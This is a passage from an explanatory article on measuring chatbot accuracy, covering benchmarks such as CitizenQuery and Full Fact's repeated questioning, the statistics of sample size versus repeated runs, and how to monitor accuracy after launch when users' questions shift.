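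Other tests cover realistic subjects but don't use questions from real users. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) introduces the Open Data Institute's test of about 22,000 questions and answers about UK government services, which the researchers generated from pages on the government's website. The ODI tested 11 models and found that "high variance and 'long tails'" undermine trust in them. The test covers far more than a few questions about the prime minister would. But it reflects what the government has published, which may differ from what people ask, and it would tend to leave out questions that no page answers.

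It is still hard to find a study that tests the same systems on both a standard test and a random sample of users' questions, and grades both the same way. Without such a study, nobody can say how much standard scores usually differ from accuracy in real use.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact instead puts the same questions to leading models every day and assesses the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, as its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks, for which staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned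 a coherent answer altogether.

This is much better than a spot check for finding out whether a chatbot's answers are stable, but it isn't a representative evaluation. Full Fact describes questions that range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support, which sounds like a choice of subjects and not a random draw from what people ask. Repeating them doesn't make up for there being only 22. If a tester asks n questions r times each, the variance of the average score is

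variance = (B + W/r) / n

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. More runs shrink only the second part. Suppose a chatbot is 70 percent accurate, with B at 0.15 and W at 0.06. Even if the 22 questions were a random sample, one run of each would give a margin of about 19 points, and 70 daily runs would only reduce it to 16.

The chamber's employee should therefore spend most of her time on new questions. With the same invented variances, asking 323 questions three times each would give a margin of error of 4.5 points, while asking 969 different questions once each would give 2.9. She should still repeat a few dozen questions, because two visitors who ask the same thing should get the same answer.

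Full Fact also publishes its questions and model answers, which lets anyone check its work but risks contamination. A deployer can avoid that risk by keeping its own questions private.

### After launch

The emails the chamber received before launch are only a rough guide to what visitors will ask a chatbot, because people choose their questions partly by what they believe it can do. In the calculus example from Vafa and colleagues, those choices made the weaker model do better in practice. They prove that this can happen with any two models if one gets right every question the other does, unless one of them is always right or always wrong. A fixed set of test questions can't detect this effect, because it gives both models the same mix.

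Suppose visitors learn that the chamber's chatbot can answer questions about small firms, and the mix of questions shifts from 10/30/60 to 5/20/75. Accuracy in use falls from 69.5 to about 66 percent, although the chatbot is no worse on any kind of question. The employee can estimate the new accuracy without marking more answers, by sorting a few hundred recent questions into the three groups and applying the new shares to the old results. This works only if the new questions within each group are about as hard as the old ones.

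She should therefore also draw and mark a fresh random sample from the chatbot's own logs after the first few weeks, and again whenever the supplier changes the model or the search tool. Even with 323 questions in each sample, a change of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The logs will not include people who went back to phoning the office after one wrong answer about a plumber.
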